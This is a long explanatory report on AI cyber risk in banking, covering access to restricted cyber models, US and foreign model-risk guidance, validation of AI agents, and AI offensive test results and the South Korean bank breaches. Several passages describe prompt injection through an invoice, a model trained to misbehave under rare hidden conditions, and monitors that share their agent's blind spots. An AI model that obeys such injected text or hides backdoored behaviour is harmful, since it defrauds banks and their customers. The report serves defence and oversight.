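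The suspension lasted 19 days, and no bank is known to have suffered an attack because of it. But banks abroad learned that they could lose a defensive tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. The ESRB complained that American institutions mostly got access first, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI initially offered its restricted models to institutions in the EU, and that the later expansion left out some member states. Crisanto and colleagues' list of countries newly admitted to Glasswing in June includes seven of the EU's 27 members. The ESRB fears that unequal access could become permanent if governments control these models as a technology with military uses, as they once controlled encryption. It also worries that a foreign government could use access to put pressure on Europe.

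The ESRB's description of the suspension was already out of date when its warning became public on 7 July. The worry about dependence still applies, because the government that restored access could withdraw it again. The EU has only one prominent developer, the French company Mistral. The ESRB thinks the EU's AI Act may help with some of these problems. The Act covers foreign models sold in Europe, but the ESRB does not explain how it would make a company sell a model there.

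Australia's bank supervisor, APRA, is concerned that a foreign regulator's decision could interrupt a bank's critical business, which it calls "sovereign access" risk. In a speech on 24 June, during the suspension, one of its members listed this risk alongside cyber risk and reliance on a few suppliers, as Crisanto and colleagues describe. How much it matters depends on what the bank uses the model for. A bank that loses a tool for scanning code is back where it was in March and can carry on working. But if the bank has built the model into the software that screens payments or answers customers, losing it causes an outage. That bank needs a second model ready, preferably from a supplier in a different country.

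### How long controlled access helps

Controlled access gives defenders a head start until attackers can get an equally good model. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were about four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

By that estimate, open models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. JPMorgan and the other launch partners therefore had four to seven months to find and fix flaws. Organisations that joined on 2 June had two to five months, and most small banks had none. All of these periods had ended by December. The institute also estimated that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 were about eight months behind the leading American model, so they would match Mythos Preview at about the same time.

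Banks should probably now plan as if criminals can download a model about as good as the one that alarmed supervisors in April, though the lag may have changed since July and a model that matches another in tests may do worse in a real attack. Selected defenders can get better models, so controlled access still gives them a lead over attackers, but that lead does little for a bank that has not installed the patches from the first round.

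Anthropic and OpenAI also decide for themselves whom to admit, and neither answers to a bank supervisor. A supervisor might instead put a little-known firm that processes payments for hundreds of small banks ahead of a famous bank with a large security staff. Aldasoro and colleagues want financial authorities to work with national security agencies so that defenders get access before attackers do. Financial authorities know which firms would be hardest to replace, and that knowledge may be the most useful thing they can offer an AI company.

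### Small banks and the interests of large ones

Coordination through a few large institutions could leave small banks further behind. All the financial members of Glasswing that Crisanto and colleagues name are very large, and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure wants members with the resources to contribute to its projects. The G7 group warned in 2025 that firms without AI expertise might be especially vulnerable.

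This is less unfair when the flaw is in shared software. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in a common operating system and the developer repairs it, a village savings bank gets the same patch. Small banks also tend to buy their software rather than write it, so giving their suppliers access to a strong model may help them more than having access themselves. But patches from big banks' searches do not help with an old firewall that a small bank has set up badly, or with a niche product that no large bank uses. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use frontier models together. In the earlier example, 100 small banks could share one search of the niche product for $20,000 each.

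Large banks may also use their position to serve their own interests. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer were among several big companies that asked in November for more influence over AI policy. A JPMorgan executive chairs the Alliance, whose official plan includes advising on legislation. JPMorgan buys a great deal of AI, competes with smaller banks and could face lawsuits after a breach, so it has a stake in almost any rule the Alliance might recommend.

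The Alliance's advice may still be good. Large banks lose money when shared software fails, and the example shows why others benefit when those banks pay for searches. The risk is greater when large banks help decide who gets early access, or write standards that only a bank with hundreds of security staff can meet. Publishing the Alliance's policy advice and giving smaller banks a vote would make this easier to check. Its leaders say they want to consult small utilities, which they think can teach larger companies much about handling a crisis, but consultation protects a small firm less than a vote does.

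### Whether a cyber agency should lead instead

Supervisors also know more about banks than about AI. Crisanto and colleagues, who work with supervisors, say that authorities will need to invest in expertise, and both the G7 group and the ESRB agree. An examiner has the power to ask a bank whether it can control its AI agents, but that power is of limited use if the examiner cannot tell whether the answer is right. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which is not a financial body, runs the best public tests of what the models can do. The European Commission plans to have its own capacity for testing models in 2027.

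Supervisors can hire or borrow specialists, but their power over banks creates a problem that is harder to solve. A supervisor that can make a bank disclose a flaw can also punish the bank for having it, so a bank may well tell a supervisor only what it must and tell a neutral coordinator more. Moussouris made a related point about the Treasury, which lacks the relationships that software developers and researchers have built with the CERT Coordination Center over decades. Banks are used to dealing with the Treasury, but most of the people who have to write the patches are not.

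Banks also share much of their software with other industries. On the day the White House launched Gold Eagle, CISA and other agencies warned that Russian hackers were attacking vulnerable network equipment in communications, energy and finance, according to S&P Global. Suppose 300 companies in other industries use the component from the earlier example and would also save $50,000 each. Together with the banks' $5 million, the total saving would be $20 million. If a thorough search cost $8 million, a body that counted only the banks' savings would reject it, although society would gain $12 million. Aldasoro and colleagues' argument therefore supports coordination among everyone who uses the software, including companies outside finance.

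That favours having a cyber security agency work on the flaws themselves. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given this job to CISA and that the government should rebuild the agency's staff and partnerships. But CISA lost many of its staff in 2025. The government also abolished a council that had let companies and officials meet privately without breaking competition law. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that private groups could move faster than the government but would lack its intelligence and that legal protection.

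Financial authorities would still have plenty to do if a cyber agency led the response. They can identify the suppliers whose failure would stop payments, make banks install patches, and rehearse an outage with central banks abroad. CMORG already divides the work in roughly this way, with the National Cyber Security Centre as a member. JPMorgan's choice of partners suggests that banks see the limits of working alone, since six of the Alliance's nine founders, including Berkshire Hathaway Energy, were energy or telecommunications companies.

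## The view that model risk supervision is a good basis for governing AI

Bank supervisors may be short of AI specialists, but they have long asked banks whether their mathematical models work. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look suspicious. Some people think the methods for controlling model risk, the harm a bad model can do, would also work for newer kinds of AI. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Patrick Harker formerly ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which examines banks.

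The main American text is joint guidance issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

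### How a bank would check a fraud-detection model

Suppose a bank builds software that scores every outgoing payment for signs of fraud, and staff hold and review those with high scores. The example and its figures are made up, but the steps come from SR 26-2.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The scoring software qualifies because it uses statistics to estimate how likely fraud is. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules, such as holding every transfer above $10,000, do not qualify.

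Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The entry for a payments model might record who is responsible for it, which payments it covers and where its data come from. Bank regulators want enough detail for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together.

The bank then decides how much the model matters, which the agencies call its materiality. This depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, which is how much of the business relies on its output. The fraud model is highly material because it screens every payment and protects customers' money. For a less material model, such as one that predicts how many people will visit a branch on Tuesday, the bank may only need to list it and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something important. Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which comes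 from complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. Validation includes checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data suit the job. Suppose the developers trained the fraud model mostly on account takeovers, in which a criminal logs in from an unfamiliar device. The model may have learned to flag unfamiliar devices, and would then miss authorised push payment fraud, where the real customer pays from their own phone.

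The developers also test the model on payments outside its training data. These can come from the same months as the training data (an out-of-sample test) or from later months (an out-of-time test). The out-of-time test is more useful here because criminals change their methods, so a model that does well on March's payments may do badly on June's.

Someone should also try to find fault with the model throughout its life. The agencies call this "effective challenge" and want it to come from people with the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who notices the problem with unfamiliar devices but cannot delay the launch does not meet that standard.

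Once the model is running, the bank can compare its output with what happened, a check the agencies call outcomes analysis. In the first month the bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. Criminals then learn which patterns it flags, and a few months later it catches only 60%.

| | First month | After criminals adapt |
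|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Total alerts | 50,795 | 50,595 |
| Share of alerts that are real fraud | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.498% | 99.496% |

Even in the first month, only about one alert in 63 is a real fraud. Fraud is so rare that even a good model, with a small error rate among honest payments, produces many false alarms. The last row is almost useless as a measure of quality, because a model that never flagged anything would miss every fraud and still classify 99.99% of payments correctly, which is more than this model does.

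Missed frauds have doubled, and the bank should detect this through ongoing monitoring, the regular check on whether a model still performs as expected. Monitoring works only if the bank tracks the right measure. Total alerts have fallen by just 0.4%, so a chart of them would look flat. The reviewers would see that they were finding 600 frauds a month instead of 800, but this could also mean that criminals had moved to another bank. The bank can be sure that its model has got worse only when victims report the extra 200 frauds, and some victims take months to realise they were cheated. Checking unflagged payments at random would hardly help, because a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of containing a fraud.

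A small bank would find it harder still to tell whether its model had got worse. If total fraud stays at 1,000 cases, a fall from 800 caught to 600 is far too large to be chance. But a bank with ten frauds a month would catch six or fewer in about 12% of months even if its model still detected 80% on average.

When the bank does notice, it can adjust the model, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. For example, it might hold all large payments to newly opened accounts until a better model is ready.

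Many banks would buy this software instead of building it, and the supplier might keep the code and training data secret. The agencies think the same principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the design and keep checking the results, which requires only the alerts and a record of which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

The agencies also ask banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on each other or on the same data or assumptions. Suppose the bank adds a second model that also misses 20% of frauds. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, only 40 of the 1,000 frauds get past both. If both rely on the same information about customers' devices and criminals learn to fake it, the same 200 frauds could get past both. If many banks buy the same model, the same kinds of fraud could get past all of them.

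### What changed from 2011

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, already contained most of these ideas and was more specific about how to carry them out. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Broad enough to cover many simple tools | Complex methods only |
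| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice, such as linking pay to the quality of reviews | Enough independence to be objective |
| The board | Board or its delegates approve policies every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Suppliers' models | Evidence of how the supplier developed the model, and a plan for losing it | Understanding and monitoring of the model, with no explicit mention of such a plan |
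| Size of bank | No threshold at first, though the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Failure to follow it | References to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The guidance is mainly relevant to banks above the $30 billion threshold, but it may also apply to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business that small banks normally avoid.

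The last row is the most controversial. Neither text was legally binding, but banks used to worry that examiners would treat SR 11-7 as if it were. In the new joint text, the agencies promise that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", which makes the promise's limits clearer. In a footnote to the joint text, the agencies warn that they may still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

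In the fraud example, an examiner therefore could not criticise the bank simply for skipping outcomes analysis. The examiner would have to show that the bank was being run unsafely as a result. That would be easier after heavy losses than before, so the change probably makes it harder to intervene early.

In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee made a related complaint about American bank supervision in general. The senator urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, and warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

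Reviewing every model once a year wastes scarce experts' time if most of the models hardly matter. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the new guidance will let banks put more of their effort into important models. Banks that do so could end up better protected than banks that followed the 2011 guidance to the letter, though others could use the same freedom to save money by checking less.

### The case for using these methods on AI

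Nobody can fully explain how the largest AI models reach their answers, but model risk supervision does not require a full explanation. The agencies accept that studying the theory behind a model is sometimes less practical than measuring how interpretable it is or comparing it with other models. If the bank eventually learns which answers were right, it can draw up a table like the one for the fraud model without knowing how the software works.

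The methods also make the user of a model responsible for showing that it suits a particular task. An AI company can test its model before release, but not for every use a bank will find. A model that summarises meetings well may be bad at explaining mortgage terms to customers. The agencies recommend reassessing a model whenever a bank extends it beyond its original purpose. This is easy to do by accident with an AI system that responds to almost any request.

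Large banks also already have staff who check models that their colleagues built, and outside examiners check that they do it properly. An industry copying this system would have to create both jobs and would need a public authority with the power to see the results.

It is harder to show that the system prevents losses. In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan's independent model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk on a huge portfolio of credit derivatives. The new model roughly halved the measured risk. The bank later lost about $6 billion on the portfolio. Its own inquiry found that staff had run the model by pasting data between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The reviewers had relied too much on test results from the office that wanted the model.

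One failure proves little, because banks do not publish the bad models that their reviewers stopped. But it shows why the agencies care about reviewers' independence and standing. Those qualities will matter at least as much when reviewers assess an AI product that senior managers are eager to launch.

### The systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

The most serious objection is that American supervisors declined to apply this guidance to the newest AI. SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and older kinds of AI, such as the fraud model in the example. In a footnote, the agencies exclude AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the guidance to national banks, gives the same reason, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving".

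That is a good reason not to write detailed instructions, which would soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason to leave the systems out, because keeping an inventory, having independent experts challenge a system and checking its results do not depend on a particular technology. New and fast-changing systems also seem to need these checks more than a credit score that has worked for ten years does.

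SR 11-7 applied only to methods with quantitative output, so it was always doubtful whether it covered a chatbot, and the agencies may not have removed any protection. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that banks now have to work out for themselves how to handle many concerns about AI, especially about agents. The article also cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. The growth figure is less alarming than it sounds, because few people were using generative AI in 2021.

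Because of the exclusion, SR 26-2 covers the software that calculates a fraud score but not an AI agent that decides what to do about it. Suppose an agent takes over reviewing the fraud model's alerts and wrongly releases 10% of the frauds the model has caught. In the first month, 80 more frauds go through, raising the total missed from 200 to 280. The model's detection rate is still 80%, so a bank that monitors only the model would not notice the problem.

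Banks must still manage the risks of the excluded systems. The agencies expect banks to use their ordinary risk management to set controls for any tool outside the guidance, and they can still act against unsafe practices. Consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same argument. But a general duty to manage risk gives banks little help with practical questions, such as how many tests an agent should pass before it can move money.

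In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. More than seven months later, they do not appear to have published it.

The OCC acted on its own in issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners dated 4 November. The OCC (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is a new name for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The term does not refer here to machines that are cleverer than people. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems outside the April guidance. It discloses that it used AI to help write the document, which a person then reviewed.

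The framework's sixteen components cover topics such as an agent's permitted uses, human oversight, testing and recovery from failures. It sorts systems by the harm they could do, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, more than by their technical sophistication. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

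The OCC's approach is better for agents than SR 26-2, which leaves out fixed rules however much damage they could do. A customer who loses money to a wrong payment is harmed whether a statistical model or a fixed rule caused it.

The OCC, however, suggests only that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for agents, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may adapt how often they check a system, and how independent the checkers are, for systems that change quickly, give varying answers or depend on a supplier's updates. "Adapt" could mean checking more often, but a bank could also take it as permission to use less independent reviewers.

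The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have not joined it. The OCC expects to update it regularly, which addresses the concern that AI guidance would soon be out of date.

State authorities have also responded to the gaps in federal guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state supervisors' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining banks' AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general urged Congress the same month to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left AI agents out of their guidance.

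### What examiners were asking about agents

American examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June they were raising it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about governance, suppliers and kill switches (ways to shut a system down quickly).

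A bank that can switch off an AI agent also needs to be able to explain how it would handle the unfinished work. Suppose staff stop an agent partway through paying 1,000 suppliers. They have to know exactly which payments have gone out, or they may pay some suppliers twice and others not at all. The bank also needs people who can make the remaining payments by hand. If it has moved those people to other work, stopping the agent also stops the payments.

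Anand and colleagues reported that in October the questions became more pointed and turned to autonomous systems, agents in cyber defence and Chinese technology. Some of their sources feared that rogue agents could undermine global financial stability.

Control is difficult in cyber defence, for example, because an agent with enough access to shut out an intruder could also do serious damage if an attacker took it over.

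The question about Chinese technology covers several risks. A bank that sends its data to a Chinese company's servers must consider who can read the data. A bank that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers largely avoids that problem, and the model will not change unless the bank changes it. In that respect, it is easier to validate than an American model that the bank rents over the internet. But the developer could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances that ordinary tests would miss. Outcomes analysis is of little use against this, because past results may look perfect until the hidden behaviour appears.

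These reports describe questions rather than rules, and examiners may disagree about what counts as a good answer. The questions still matter, because a bank that has to explain to an examiner which people can stop its AI agents will probably find out beforehand. A footnote about general risk management would not make it do that.

### Guidance in other countries

Other countries have made different choices about which firms and systems to cover.

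| Guidance | Who it applies to | Force | Dates | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Non-binding, with no criticism for non-compliance alone | Since 17 April 2026 | Excluded |
| US: OCC framework | Banks that the OCC supervises | Non-binding guide for examiners | Since 4 November 2026 | Included, and a main subject |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectations | Since 17 May 2024 | No specific treatment |
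| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectations | From 1 May 2027 | Autonomy counts towards a model's risk rating |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectations | In stages, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Included, with more guidance possible |
| South Korea: AI guidelines | All financial companies, including fintech firms | Self-regulatory | From 22 June 2026 | AI to assist people, with rules for agents under study |

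The British text comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The authority defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do, and includes systems with qualitative output. A chatbot could therefore count as a model, although the text dates from May 2023, before banks made much use of AI agents. For newer technologies, the authority asks banks to consider how well they can explain a model and whether its data are biased.

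In September 2025, Canada's supervisor, OSFI, published a guideline that extends model risk management to insurers and other institutions as well as banks. It expressly includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model, and banks must consider a model's autonomy when rating its risk. Canada took the opposite approach to SR 26-2 by expanding the existing framework to cover new technology.

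The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued separate guidelines for AI on 7 October 2026. They cover generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should have oversight and risk management systems by October 2027, and controls over the whole life of an AI system by October 2028. Each institution can adjust the details to its own level of risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

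Financial institutions in Singapore also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This matters because few banks will build their own frontier models.

The long timetable gives small firms time to prepare, but it is slow for AI. By October 2028, the models that banks were using when MAS issued the guidelines will probably be several generations old. Further guidance on agents may come even later, since MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

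South Korea's guidelines are the quickest to take effect and the least binding. The Financial Services Commission, or FSC (2026), announced them on 18 June, to take effect four days later. Companies apply the seven principles at their own discretion, but uses of AI covered by the country's general AI law must still comply with it. Under one principle, AI should for now only assist people, and the person supervising it has final responsibility for decisions. The FSC also wants to prepare rules on the responsibility and authority of AI agents that recommend products or make payments, and to test agents in a controlled setting.

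The Korean principle gives customers a specific person to hold responsible, but it is hard to apply to agents that do a large volume of work. Spending one minute on each of the fraud model's 50,795 alerts would take about five full-time staff, and spending one minute on each of the 10 million payments would take more than 1,000. Even reviewing only the alerts might not provide much protection, because more than 98% are false alarms and a tired reviewer may start to release payments out of habit.

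The Monetary Authority of Singapore assumes that AI agents will work too fast for people to supervise every step. In July it published a white paper with banks and technology firms that proposes automatic checkpoints. These verify and record each action before an agent takes it, and confirm that it is within set limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Firms have tried the approach in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

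### Validating a system that keeps changing

Most of the requirements that model risk supervision places on people also apply to AI agents. A bank should know which agents it runs, who is responsible for each one and who has the power to stop it. The tests are harder to apply, because they work best on a model that turns numbers into another number and stays the same until the bank decides to change it.

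A supplier can change a rented AI model while the bank is still validating it. If validation takes six weeks and a new version replaces the old one every eight, the bank spends three-quarters of its time using a version it has not finished validating. The bank may be able to negotiate a right to keep each version longer. But old versions can have security flaws that newer ones fix, so the bank has to choose between using a version it has not validated and keeping one that may be less secure, much as it does with software patches.

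Automated tests help, but it takes a great many to show that an agent rarely makes serious errors. To be 95% confident that an agent sends money to the wrong account in fewer than one task in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 test tasks in a row without that error. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate.) A computer might run 30,000 tests overnight, but somebody has to write realistic tasks and work out the right answers. After an update, the bank has to run all the tests again because the old results came from a different system.

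Agents also work in many steps, so small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent and it does not correct them. A bank that tests each step separately could easily overestimate the agent's reliability.

Banks often can't tell what the right outcome of an AI agent's work would have been. When a fraud model classifies a payment as probably fraudulent, the bank usually learns later whether it was. An agent that negotiates with a customer in debt might reach a fair settlement, but the bank never sees how different terms would have turned out. Reviewers can judge a sample of such cases, as they do with human staff, but their judgments are less precise than a count of missed frauds.

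Attackers make all these figures less reliable. A criminal can hide an instruction in an invoice, and an agent that reads the invoice may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, does not work on a model that only processes numbers. An agent might handle 30,000 ordinary invoices perfectly and still fail on this one, because the criminal can keep rewording the instruction until it works. The bank therefore needs people who can test the agent by attacking it, a skill more common among security testers than among the statisticians who validate credit models.

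The damage also depends on what the agent can do. A hidden instruction can cause an immediate loss if the agent can send payments itself, whereas if it can only draft them, a person can still reject the payment. A bank should therefore validate an agent together with its tools and permissions, and do so again when it adds a tool, even if the agent's AI model has not changed.

The checkpoints in the Singapore white paper are therefore a more promising way to handle supplier updates than faster validation. A checkpoint might reject any payment above $10,000 or to an account outside an approved list. Those limits hold whichever version of the model the agent uses, provided the agent cannot alter the checkpoint or the list. Under SR 26-2, such a checkpoint would not count as a model because it is a fixed rule, but it may protect the bank better than any statistical test of the agent.

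Limits like these do not stop errors that stay within them. An agent that wrongly sends 100 payments of $9,000 to an approved supplier has paid out $900,000 without breaking a rule. The bank could add a daily limit, but if it sets the limits too low, staff will have to approve so many exceptions that the agent saves them no work. The bank still needs monitoring to catch the mistakes that the limits allow.

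At this scale, AI will probably have to do some of the monitoring. The FSC is already looking for ways to use AI to supervise agents. But a checker can share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, which creates the same aggregate risk as in the example of the two fraud models. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a month. A checker that catches 90% of them misses ten, but one built on the same model as the agent may misread the same invoices and miss far more. A bank that wanted effective challenge would choose a checker from a different developer and have people examine a sample of what it approved.

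## Whether AI attacks that work in tests work against real banks

Much of the alarm in 2026 came from tests in which AI models took over simulated company networks. None of those networks belonged to a bank, and nobody was defending them. There is also evidence from real attacks since September, including a series of break-ins at South Korean banks. The attacker in the South Korean cases mainly used a cheap model and broke into poorly protected systems.

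### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The later version may well be better, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

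The test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its designers also considered likely attacks and had the design reviewed for security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

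On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never beat it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes.

This was easier than a real attack because nobody was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start.

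The missing safeguards matter for now, because the public version should refuse to help with an attack. They will matter less once attackers can download an equally good model, which could happen by the middle of 2027 if open models are still four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July. The effect of the extra access is harder to judge. A real attacker might get similar access with a stolen password, but the test cannot show how often the models would have succeeded without that access.

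Twelve successes in a row suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Zero Energy at least 78% of the time (a 95% confidence bound). But all twelve attempts were on one network, so they are not enough to estimate what share of other companies' networks the model would beat.

The NCSC still took the result seriously enough to publish a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

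### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of an attack in more detail, the step of turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. It uses 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. For each one, an AI agent received a description of the flaw, the program's source code and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent then had two hours to write an exploit that let it run its own code where it should not be able to.

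The benchmark therefore measures how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack, but not whether it can break into a company's network, move through it or avoid detection. The result matters to a bank mainly in the dangerous days after a flaw is announced and before the patch is installed.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases with the software's standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the successful cases.

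| Type of software | Cases | Exploited, defences off | Exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 |
| The JavaScript engine in Chrome and similar browsers | 185 | 38 | 17 |
| Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) | 193 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 |

The standard defences stopped 71% of the exploits, reducing successes from 157 to 45 out of 898, or 5%. Banks normally leave such defences on, so the lower figure better reflects their exposure than the more widely quoted 157.

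Even 5% would be useful to an attacker who can choose among hundreds of flaws, and there are reasons to think that figure is too low. Each agent had only one attempt per case, and when Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits after the first two. They also counted a success only if the agent used the flaw they had given it, which excluded another 69 cases where Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw.

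OpenAI's standard safeguards blocked every attempt when Wang and colleagues switched them back on for GPT-5.5, which had solved 120 cases without them. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try to disguise the request.

The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview with defences off, though the settings may have differed. The same article reports that Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have read about the older flaws during training, so the lower score is probably closer to how it would perform on a newly announced flaw.

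In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, describes a test on real systems instead of purpose-built ones. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### The South Korean breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, somebody used AI tools to break into several South Korean financial firms and steal customer data. Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 people. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*.

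Police had confirmed leaks at seven firms by 9 October, when they enlarged their investigation team from 28 people to 43 (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). Five days later, South Korea's Financial Services Commission put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The 16 included savings banks, lenders, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses. The three large banks' figures add up to about 25,200 records, so roughly three-quarters came from other firms. The attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, the national identity numbers that Koreans use for many official purposes.

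The security company CrowdStrike found servers connected with the campaign and recovered records of the attacker's AI sessions. It published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had entered a loan inquiry service for outside brokers at one bank and a system that lets staff work from their phones at another, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

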